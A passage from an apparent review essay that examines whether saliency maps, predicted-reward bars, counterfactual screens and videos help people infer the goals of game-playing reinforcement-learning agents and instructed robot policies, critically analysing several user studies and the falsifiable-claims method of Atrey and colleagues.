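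| Object removed | New values (left, stay, right) | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

SARFA correctly ignores object A, which matters equally to every action. But object C scores almost as high as B, even though removing C only makes going right more attractive, and Puri and colleagues intend such features to score low. The penalty for disturbing the other actions is fairly mild unless their relative values change drastically.

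An object can be bright on one saliency map and absent from another of the same agent at the same moment, so readers need to know which method produced the map. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes both the blurring method and SARFA.

### One frame of Breakout

Strong Breakout players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind the bricks and scores quickly by bouncing between them and the ceiling. Greydanus and colleagues show a frame in which their agent has not begun to tunnel and the red value map is relatively faint. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall lights up in red and stays lit for the next 70 frames.

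The red patch shows only that blurring this part of the wall, in this frame, would change the agent's estimate of its future reward more than blurring most other places. A viewer is likely to conclude also that the agent has recognised a tunnel, is aiming the ball there, and wants to get the ball behind the wall. Even the researchers describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

They may be right, but the same patch would appear if the network had only learned that damage on the left tends to come before high scores. The value estimate forecasts reward, and the map marks where that forecast is sensitive without identifying the event the agent expects. The patch also belongs to the value estimate, while the policy chooses the agent's moves. The same agent's policy map, shown in blue, settled on the ball and paddle as training progressed, though the two outputs come from one network and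 may well share information about the wall. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) mirrored the bricks for another Breakout agent, and the saliency pattern did not simply move across with the tunnel.

The blue map also doesn't show which action blurring would favor. The formula squares the differences, so a bright patch shows only that blurring it would change the agent's preferences. A bright ball could mean that blurring it would make the agent move left, or that it would make the agent move right.

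Dark regions are also ambiguous. In Pong, a simple tennis game, Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent's map marked little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats its fully predictable opponent. But they blurred only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could have been following the ball from earlier frames. They acknowledge that memory matters. In a preliminary test, they weakened the agent's memory by 1% and found that this affected its decisions most just before the ball reached the paddle.

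### What viewers learned from early maps

Iyer and colleagues ran one of the first user studies, with 40 people and an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. Participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three object saliency maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second task, they watched a clip that stopped just before a decision. Half then saw screenshots of the last moments, half saw saliency maps of them, and both groups predicted the agent's next move. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

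Results varied between trials. In one, Pac-Man carried on down towards some pellets, as 60% of the map group had predicted, while 75% of the screenshot group had expected it to turn left for a cherry. In another trial, the screenshot group did better. The maps may help most when an agent does something that a human player would not, but the evidence for this is a few trials that the researchers picked out afterwards. The map group also had no screenshots, so the study can't show what a map adds to an ordinary picture.

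The best-known success for saliency comes from Greydanus and colleagues. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and showed some of them "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, whose brightness indicated the expert's most probable next action. For the control agents, these pixels had random values. Both kinds reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

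Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After the videos without maps, 67.7% said the hint-reading agent mainly used information from the ball, and after the videos with maps, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels. The share who correctly judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%.

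Every student saw the videos in the same order, no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, and the researchers report no significance test. Still, a second plain viewing seems unlikely to have led two-thirds of the students to the hint pixels, so they probably did learn something true from the maps. But the percentages correspond to 21 students who named the hint pixels and 18 who chose the control agent, so at least three students found the flaw and did not conclude that it made the agent less robust.

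### Why hint pixels are the best case

The hint pixels were visible, stayed in a fixed place and had no proper role in the game. A heat map could highlight them, and anyone who knew Breakout could see that a good player would have no use for them. An early version of the paper by Greydanus and colleagues calls the example "contrived". A contrived example was reasonable for testing the method, because the researchers needed a case in which they already knew the answer, but it limits what one can infer about other flaws.

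An agent's goal is hard to read from a saliency map because a goal has no single location on the screen. In the CoinRun training levels, a bright patch at the far right would fit both an agent that was after the coin and one that was heading for the wall beside it. The description that best predicted the agent's behaviour was "move right", which is a direction, so there is no object for the map to mark.

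A salad dressing bottle that is bright on the map is just as ambiguous, because even a robot that picks up whatever stands in that spot may need to see the bottle's edges to grip it. The operator's words are not in the camera image, so a map of the image cannot show whether the policy used them. A goal is also a pattern in behaviour across many situations, while a map describes how one output depends on the input at one moment, so even a perfectly faithful map would leave the viewer to infer the goal.

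A map can still rule out some explanations. If blurring the bottle really made no difference to the arm's movement at any point in the film, the robot would probably not be locating the bottle by sight. Maps are better at showing what information an agent uses than what it uses that information for.

### Maps as hints about the right move

Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles each. Some puzzles came with a map of the pieces that mattered to a chess program's move.

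| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Object method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes the object maps as slightly better than no map, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are correct, two of the three kinds of map made players considerably worse. Players evidently acted on what the maps marked even when it was irrelevant. Those who saw maps made with the blurring method answered faster than players without a map but solved fewer puzzles.

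The result shows that SARFA's maps can focus attention on useful pieces. But each puzzle had one correct move, so a map made from the program's move could hint at the solution. A player could benefit from that hint without learning anything about how the program chose the move. Everyone also already knew that the program was trying to win, so the experiment did not test whether SARFA helps people identify an unknown goal.

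### Adding predicted rewards

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked people to work out how an agent made its decisions in a simple strategy game. The agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. The 124 participants, who had no background in AI, were split into four groups that went through 14 of these decisions with saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. A reward bar shows how much future reward of one type, such as that for destroying an enemy fort, the agent expects from an action. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described the agent's method, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

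Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). These results do not establish that maps and bars together were better than bars alone.

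Unlike saliency maps, reward bars name outcomes and show how much reward the agent expects from each. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight who noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies, even when it had no need to attack them, had also seen the bars. However, the bars show predicted reward, which is not always what an agent pursues in new situations, and developers have to split the reward into named types before training. A VLA trained only by imitation has no such rewards to display.

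The maps in this study were also unusually informative because Anderson and colleagues changed meaningful properties instead of blurring pixels. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy or reduced an object's health, and they made a separate map for each kind of change. A viewer could therefore learn that an object's health mattered, but only because the researchers had built that concept into the map. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to understand, but it invites people to mistake a measure of sensitivity for a record of where the agent looks, and to assume that the agent recognises what it is looking at.

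More explanation did not always improve predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both maps and bars was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants with both said they had struggled to combine so much information.

### Changing the picture instead of marking it

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) describe a program that alters a game screen slightly so that the agent should choose a different action. If Pac-Man avoids the shortest route to a pill but would take it with the ghost gone, the viewer can infer that the ghost was the reason. This comes closer to answering a question about goals than a heat map does, because the viewer sees what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

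The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for scoring the game's normal points, with blue ghosts worth the most, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five screens from each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only these screens, while the others also saw altered screens made by either the new program or an older one.

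| Group | Participants | Average strategy score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older program | 28 | 1.18 |
| New program | 23 | 1.65 |

People who saw the new program's screens did significantly better than both other groups. Their advantage over the screens-only group may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered screens but could not exclude anyone in the screens-only group for that reason. The result is still notable because the altered screens produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, depending on the agent.

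Participants could earn the strategy score without fully identifying an agent's goal. For the agent that had learned to stay alive, the correct answer was "ghosts", which a participant could give even while believing that the agent chased the ghosts. The altered screens made no significant difference when participants chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowing which strategies work in Pac-Man.

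Participants who saw the new program's screens understood the agents better than people who had seen none, but were no more satisfied with their explanations. People's satisfaction can evidently understate how much they have learned as well as overstate it.

Huber and colleagues also report an earlier study of saliency maps with a similar task. Participants with maps scored 37% of the maximum, no better than people who saw the same screens without maps. This is the more direct evidence on saliency maps, and it is discouraging for their use in understanding strategies.

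### Maps of instructed robots

Developers of VLAs now publish heat maps too, but many of these show attention weights, the numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each part of its input. These heat maps may not match a saliency map, because they are made without altering the image to see whether the movement changes. A network can draw on a region that has little effect on what it does.

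Papers differ in what they claim these maps show. In *WorldGuide* (2026), the maps concentrate on objects and points of contact, which the paper presents as "explaining its strong generalization across diverse scenes and tasks". *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) calls its maps a qualitative diagnostic and warns against reading them as causal. The position in *SLIM-0.5B* is easier to defend, since a policy that memorised a movement towards an object's usual place might also attend to the object there.

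*VLA-Trace* (2026) goes beyond selected pictures by measuring how much attention overlaps with the robot and the objects. When a policy has to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it, its attention moves from the stove to the pot. A viewer who knows the instruction will probably take this to mean that the robot has moved on to its second goal. But attention overlapped more with the robot and object together than with the object alone, so the policy may partly be attending to wherever its gripper is working.

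Developers can also train a policy to produce maps that look sensible. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained so that its attention resembles human gaze. One example shows its map and the more diffuse map of an ordinary policy beside the instruction "Pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate". This training may improve the robot, but because it rewards resemblance to human gaze, that resemblance is no longer independent evidence that the policy understands the task as a person would.

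*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies the perturbation method to VLAs. It blurs random parts of the camera images, measures how far the predicted movement shifts, and attributes the shift to the blurred regions. In its examples, the policy relied on the arm and other task-relevant features in successful trials, and on background, texture and shadows in failed ones. As with the hint pixels, a heat map can mark a shadow and a viewer can recognise it as irrelevant.

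No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether saliency maps help people judge an instructed robot's goal. The closest is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), in which people watched a robot attempt 16 requested tasks and rated whether they had been given enough information to predict each outcome. They were given success rates and descriptions of failures, but no saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even for agents without instructions, researchers have used saliency maps mainly for exploratory work, and it counts only two earlier studies that moved towards systematic analysis.

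## Why saliency maps suggest explanations but do not establish them

In a 2020 ICLR paper, Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain what reinforcement-learning agents do. They concluded that the maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest ideas about an agent, which researchers then have to test. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite this conclusion.

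### What researchers had read into the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of the papers contained a total of 46 claims about agents that rested on a map. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty (87%) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

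Some of these explanations attribute feelings or beliefs to the agent. In a racing game, the bright area moved from the other cars to the on-screen countdown as the agent neared its target, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In Seaquest, a submarine game, another team wrote that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call the second claim unfalsifiable, which is a little harsh, since one could check whether the agent reacts to divers and enemies in the same way. But the claim as written does not specify any result that would count against it.

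The survey is narrower than its percentages suggest, because 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper. It also measured whether researchers had checked their claims, not whether the claims were false. Researchers tested three of the claims with experiments, and the results agreed with the claim each time. For example, one team suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet nearby, and the agent went past without eating it. But researchers may be more likely to publish a test that supports their claim, so these three cases are a poor guide to the other 43.

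### Turning a reading into a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in one form:

{concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout tunnel from the previous section, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The form separates what the map contains (X) from what the viewer adds (R and B).

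The researcher then changes the game and checks whether saliency follows the concept. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object before the game draws the screen. They reasoned that a trained network no longer changes, so if it has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it appears on the screen.

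They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Intervention | Changes the game's state | Changes the concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the input. In Breakout, for example, a half-blurred ball can never appear, so the network never saw one in training and may respond to it erratically. A semantics-preserving change keeps the concept intact and produces a screen the game could draw. If a change also alters something else that matters, it is called a fat-hand change, and the experimenter can't tell which alteration caused the result.

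The same change can belong to different rows for different claims. Moving a tunnel to the other side of the wall preserves the concept "a tunnel", but not "a tunnel near the ball".

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Breakout, they moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and strengthened when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but saliency still did not simply follow the tunnel. The saliency on the tunnel in the original frame evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

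They took this as a sign that the agent does not aim at every possible tunnel. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because they compared maps and did not report where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim at a tunnel that is faint on the map.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player walks through a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Because Amidar is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps.

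All four changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, for maps made by removing objects and maps made by blurring.

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blurring maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
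| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 |

In the paper's results, only the fixed score gave an insignificant object-map correlation, although the text describes the correlations as insignificant for all but one change. The p-values are doubtful anyway, because they match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive moments as independent. The size of the correlations matters more, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation, so a viewer could not have judged from the map how badly the agent was playing.

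However, the maps did reveal that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, which was surprising because a human player could ignore it. They did not show how the agent used the score. The fall in reward doesn't settle that either, since a score that jumps about or starts at 3,000 is unfamiliar and might disrupt even a network that had never used the score to navigate.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. The evidence was that enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and found only weak correlations between distance and object saliency, positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

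The blurring maps illustrate their argument better. All five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was reliably different from zero. A viewer who correctly noticed the original pattern would probably have been wrong to think that distance caused it.

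Even so, the agent may have learned to avoid dangerous enemies. The researchers measured distance as horizontal plus vertical separation, but danger in Amidar presumably depends on the passages between the enemy and the player. They also did not report whether moving the enemies affected how well the agent avoided them.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that a concept the agent has learned will be about equally salient wherever it appears. But saliency measures how much the output changes when one thing is altered, which can depend on what else is on the screen. If an agent can work out its next move from either of two cues, blurring either one alone changes nothing, so both are dark on the map even though the agent relies on them.

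When saliency does not follow a concept, the experimenter learns that brightness is an unreliable sign of that concept. To find out whether the agent has learned the concept, the experimenter still has to measure behaviour B. Of the three cases, only the Amidar score case measured behaviour, using total reward.

The study also covers only two games and one training algorithm, and the researchers picked claims they found atypical, interesting or popular. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and present the method as their main contribution. The three cases therefore show ways a reading of a saliency map can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often such readings fail.

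### Unfaithful maps and mistaken readers

An interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong because the map misrepresents the network or because the viewer misreads an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, looked for the first problem. They criticise Atrey and colleagues for relying on manual inspection of maps both to form hypotheses and to verify them. This criticism is fair for forming hypotheses, but in Amidar, Atrey and colleagues verified theirs using saliency measured in fixed boxes around each object.

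Huber and colleagues tested five saliency methods on agents playing four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. For most methods, they did. But the blurring maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. This happened because the formula adds up changes in the scores of all the actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned. The original maps are therefore weak evidence of why an agent made a particular move.

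In their other test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is faithful, the agent's output should recover quickly. No method did consistently well. On Pac-Man, SARFA, the method designed to pick out what matters to the chosen action, scored 1.7 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.06 for a random map. When random noise covered them, it scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. Using noise to make the maps raised the score with noise to 1.12 but lowered the score with black pixels to about that of a random map.

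A fidelity score thus depends partly on how the tester hides information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem for image classifiers, where results vary with the size of the altered regions and what replaces them.

Pong clearly illustrates the second problem, in which people misread an accurate map. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps of Pong agents mark the ball and both paddles. The maps look reassuring because a sensible player would watch these objects. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, and the vertical positions of the paddle and ball have a correlation above 0.99. An agent can therefore do well by lining itself up with the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell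 to the level of random play.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on the fidelity of such maps. But the maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle. Viewers went wrong by assuming that the agent used the paddle as a person would, perhaps to aim the return shot away from it. The researchers discovered the shortcut in a different kind of agent, whose decisions they could read as explicit rules. One rule compared the heights of the two paddles, and a heat map cannot show a comparison between two objects.

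Readers can also be wrong to assume that an agent will go for the object that is brightest on a saliency map. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes an agent playing Minecraft that had to choose between a real tree and a "villager-tree", a game character that looked like a tree. The saliency maps passed the test with randomised weights and were slightly brighter on the real tree, but in at least one run the agent attacked the villager. One run and a slight difference in brightness prove little, but predicting the agent's target from the map would have failed in that run.

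People still often infer an agent's goal from a saliency map. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents a map from the game Seaquest with the explanation that the agent "moves up to rescue the diver". The map marks the submarine, the diver and the oxygen gauge. A submarine that is short of oxygen also has to go up, so the same map would fit an agent that was surfacing for air. The paper also tests the effect of removing marked objects, and in another scene the agent changed course when the researchers removed a shark. Removing the diver while leaving the oxygen low, and then keeping the diver while refilling the oxygen, would help to show whether the agent moved up for the diver or for air.

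### A defence of saliency maps

The best defence of saliency maps comes from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which compares total saliency on each object across many agents. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents were unaffected. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

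Here, saliency maps predicted a weakness that was not visible in the scores, since QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents in the normal game. The main patterns also appeared in maps made with three other methods. The result shows how much the choice of algorithm matters, because Atrey and colleagues had tested only A2C agents.

A second experiment comes closer to identifying a goal. The researchers trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls, then gave them 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been more salient, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents that had never been rewarded for the second ball still sometimes played it, and that ball had kept some saliency. But one could have made mostly the same predictions from the training rewards.

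In a third experiment, a simulated human arm learned to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agent relied more on its sense of its own joints than on vision. Saliency on the buttons was higher for agents trained with moving buttons. This suggests that the agents trained with fixed buttons had memorised the positions, like the robot arm that closed on empty space, but the paper presents memorisation only as a possibility.

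These results are a reason not to dismiss saliency maps, but they support most of what Atrey and colleagues recommended. The paper itself says that saliency "alone cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used by the policy", which is why it adds behavioural tests. It also notes that saliency totals for each object can obscure relations such as distance, so they might well miss the Pong shortcut.

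*Embodied Interpretability* similarly reports that, for robots that follow instructions, the share of saliency on irrelevant features predicts how well a policy performs in new conditions. This makes saliency maps useful for deciding which policies to worry about.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) are more pessimistic in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They argue that an explanation of a complex network can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell", because nobody knows the network's true inner workings. They have rebuilt the Atari console in a form that saliency methods can analyse, so that researchers can compare a map with a fully known mechanism. This should help to test the methods, although a console has no learned goal to discover. Their argument goes too far, because a failed prediction can show that an explanation is wrong even when nobody knows the mechanism. For example,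 it became clear that the Pong agents needed the opponent's paddle as soon as it disappeared.

Changing the game can also produce results that are hard to interpret. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that only altering the environment can expose shortcuts like the one in Pong. They altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them no harder for people, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall. If agents are this fragile, a fall in score after one change is weak evidence for any particular shortcut. It helps to add a control change of similar size, as in the experiment with the brick colours, and to look at the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

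### A caption and a bright key

Atrey and colleagues did not study instructed agents, but their method applies readily to them. Suppose a viewer watches a film of an agent with the caption "get the key" and a saliency map on which the key is bright. The viewer will naturally conclude that the agent wants the key. But the viewer got that goal from the caption, and also used the caption to decide which bright patch mattered, so the map seems to confirm a goal that it cannot test.

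In the paper's form, the reading becomes: {the key} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to find the object that the instruction names}, resulting in {going to the key wherever it is when told to get it, and to another object when told to get that instead}. At least two other policies could produce the same film and the same bright key. One always takes the key, whatever the instruction. The other goes to the place where the key usually is and needs to see the key only to grip it. Adding a gem to the scene makes it possible to tell them apart:

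| Scene and instruction | Finds the named object | Always takes the key | Goes to the key's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual positions, "get the key" | Key | Key | Key |
| Key and gem swapped, "get the key" | Key | Key | Gem |
| Usual positions, "get the gem" | Gem | Key | Key |

Changing the instruction tests the full claim that the agent pursues the key because it was told to. That claim fails if the agent still takes the key when told to get the gem. "It wants the key" could still be true in the sense that the agent always pursues keys. Swapping the two objects tests this weaker claim, which fails if the agent goes to the gem when told to get the key.

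In these tests, an agent that repeatedly and competently took the wrong object would refute the claim, but one that stopped or wandered might only have been confused by the new scene or sentence. The gem should also be something the agent can pick up when asked. Moving the key behind a locked door would be a fat-hand change, because an agent that wanted the key might not be able to open the door.

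Comparing saliency maps made under different instructions gives better evidence than a single captioned map, provided that only the instruction changes. *APT* (2026), a paper on training VLAs, does this with attention maps. It keeps the image fixed and names each of four objects in turn. In its examples, attention concentrates around the named object.

A map's meaning also depends on which attention it displays. *VLA-Trace* distinguishes the image regions linked to a word in the instruction from the regions the policy uses to produce a movement. If a key is bright on the first kind of map, the network has connected the word "key" with the object, but the arm might still move without using that connection.

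*APT* therefore describes its maps as qualitative evidence and separately reports how often the robot followed the instruction, whether or not it completed the movement. On the set of tasks where its policy and π0.5 differed most, its policy followed the instruction in 82% of trials and π0.5 in 62%.

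## Whether people can name an agent's goal, and whether they know when they are wrong

Few researchers have asked people to name an agent's goal, recorded how sure they were, and checked their answers. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did all three in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward, and showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions.

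In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. An energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. One agent earned a reward of 1 for each dot, and another earned 1 for each energy pill or blue ghost. A third earned 0.5 for every time step it stayed alive. The last agent lost 0.5 for every time step it survived, so training pushed it to die quickly. The researchers included this goal to find out whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

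Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision on that screen. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent had and rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The questions used the same 20 screens for all four agents, so participants could not tell the goal from the screen alone. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

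Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation
- a chart and short summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map, which highlights what most affects the agent's choice of that action

Afterwards, participants rated how easy each kind of explanation made it to identify the goal and how well it helped them understand the goal.

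| Explanation | Goal named correctly | Ease (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The videos, which work by showing more of the agent's behaviour, did best by a wide margin. But people who watched them still chose the wrong goal almost half the time, even though there were only four options and the researchers had designed them to produce visibly different play.

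With the saliency maps, people did about as well as they would have by guessing. Of the 100 participants, 33 got all four questions wrong, compared with about 32 expected from guessing, and five got at least three right, the same number expected from guessing. SARFA's maps had helped chess players, but those players already knew the program's goal.

With the predicted rewards, people did better than chance overall only because of the agent that tried to die, which was the only one with negative rewards. Even with this fairly plain clue, they identified that agent just 50.5% of the time. Their accuracy for the other three agents was close to chance.

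The ratings poorly predicted which explanations helped people name the agent's goal. People felt that the next-action sentences helped them understand the goal almost as well as the videos did, but they named it correctly little more than half as often with the sentences as with the videos. The predicted rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in both ratings. Participants may have thought they understood the agent because sentences such as "the agent moves left" are easy to follow.

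### How confident people were when they were wrong

The next table shows how often people were right at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It combines the two lowest levels because few people chose "very unconfident".

| Explanation | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) |
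| Predicted rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) |
| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) |

Participants marked 859 of their 1,600 answers as confident or very confident, and about 38% of those were right, compared with 33% of neutral answers and 29% of unconfident ones. Nearly all of this weak link between confidence and accuracy comes from the videos. For the other three explanations combined, participants were right 29% of the time when confident or very confident, 29% when neutral and 28% when unconfident.

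People who felt very confident after reading a next-action sentence were right only 20.8% of the time, the lowest accuracy at any confidence level for that explanation. Accuracy was nearly identical at the three middle levels (28.6% to 29.7%), so the steady decline with rising confidence that Towers and colleagues describe depends on the two ends of the scale. There were 48 very confident answers and only nine very unconfident ones, so the decline may be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that people who felt very confident were no more accurate than the others.

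These ratings are not probabilities, but their exact meaning matters much less when people are right no more often than by guessing. Suppose, cautiously, that "confident" meant a 40% chance of being right and "very confident" meant 60%. People who chose those ratings for saliency maps would then have expected to be right 45% of the time on average. They were right 24% of the time, which makes them overconfident by 21 percentage points. If the words meant 70% and 90%, they were overconfident by 51 points.

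| Explanation | Right when confident or very confident | Overconfidence if the words mean 40% and 60% | Overconfidence if they mean 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 57% | −13 points | 17 points |
| Predicted rewards | 37% | 7 points | 37 points |
| Next action | 28% | 17 points | 47 points |
| Saliency map | 24% | 21 points | 51 points |

The paper's conclusion that people were generally overconfident is therefore well supported for saliency maps and next-action sentences. For the videos, whether it holds depends on what people meant by "confident".

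People had some sense of which explanations helped them. They were confident or very confident in 68% of their answers about videos and 47% of their answers about saliency maps. But they were less than half as accurate with saliency maps as with videos, so their confidence should have fallen further.

### Which goals people chose by mistake

For all four agents, the goal that people chose most often after seeing a saliency map was wrong. For example, in 37 of the 100 answers about the agent that tried to die, people chose eating dots as its goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which features matter for a goal. If so, a viewer who sees which features the network relies on will infer the goal for which a person would rely on those features.

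The maps may steer people towards particular wrong answers, but the survey is weak evidence that they do. For the dot-eating agent, 30 people chose the most popular wrong goal and 27 chose the right one. If we treat all 400 answers as independent, their pattern is compatible with people choosing goals regardless of which agent they saw (p ≈ 0.2). Overall accuracy was 22.5%, only about one standard error below 25%, so the maps evidently did not help people identify the goal.

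Each goal was correct for about 100 questions. After reading the next-action sentences, participants chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible. That could explain the low count for "lose a life", but it doesn't easily explain why participants chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" least often, since hunting blue ghosts is also a sensible way to play.

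Whatever its cause, this preference for answering "survive" made people look better at recognising the surviving agent than they were. They identified that agent correctly 46.5% of the time, but they also said "survive" in 41 of the 100 answers about the dot-eating agent. A single move often gives little evidence of an agent's goal, since agents with different goals preferred the same move in nine of the 20 situations. When the evidence is this weak, people have to rely on which goal seemed likely before they saw the move.

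The videos were also ambiguous. People said the dot-eating agent's goal was energy pills and ghosts 46 times and gave the right answer 41 times. Dots and pills lie along the same corridors, so an agent trying to eat one will often eat the other. An agent that runs at a ghost in order to die may also look as if it is hunting the ghost.

### What limits the survey

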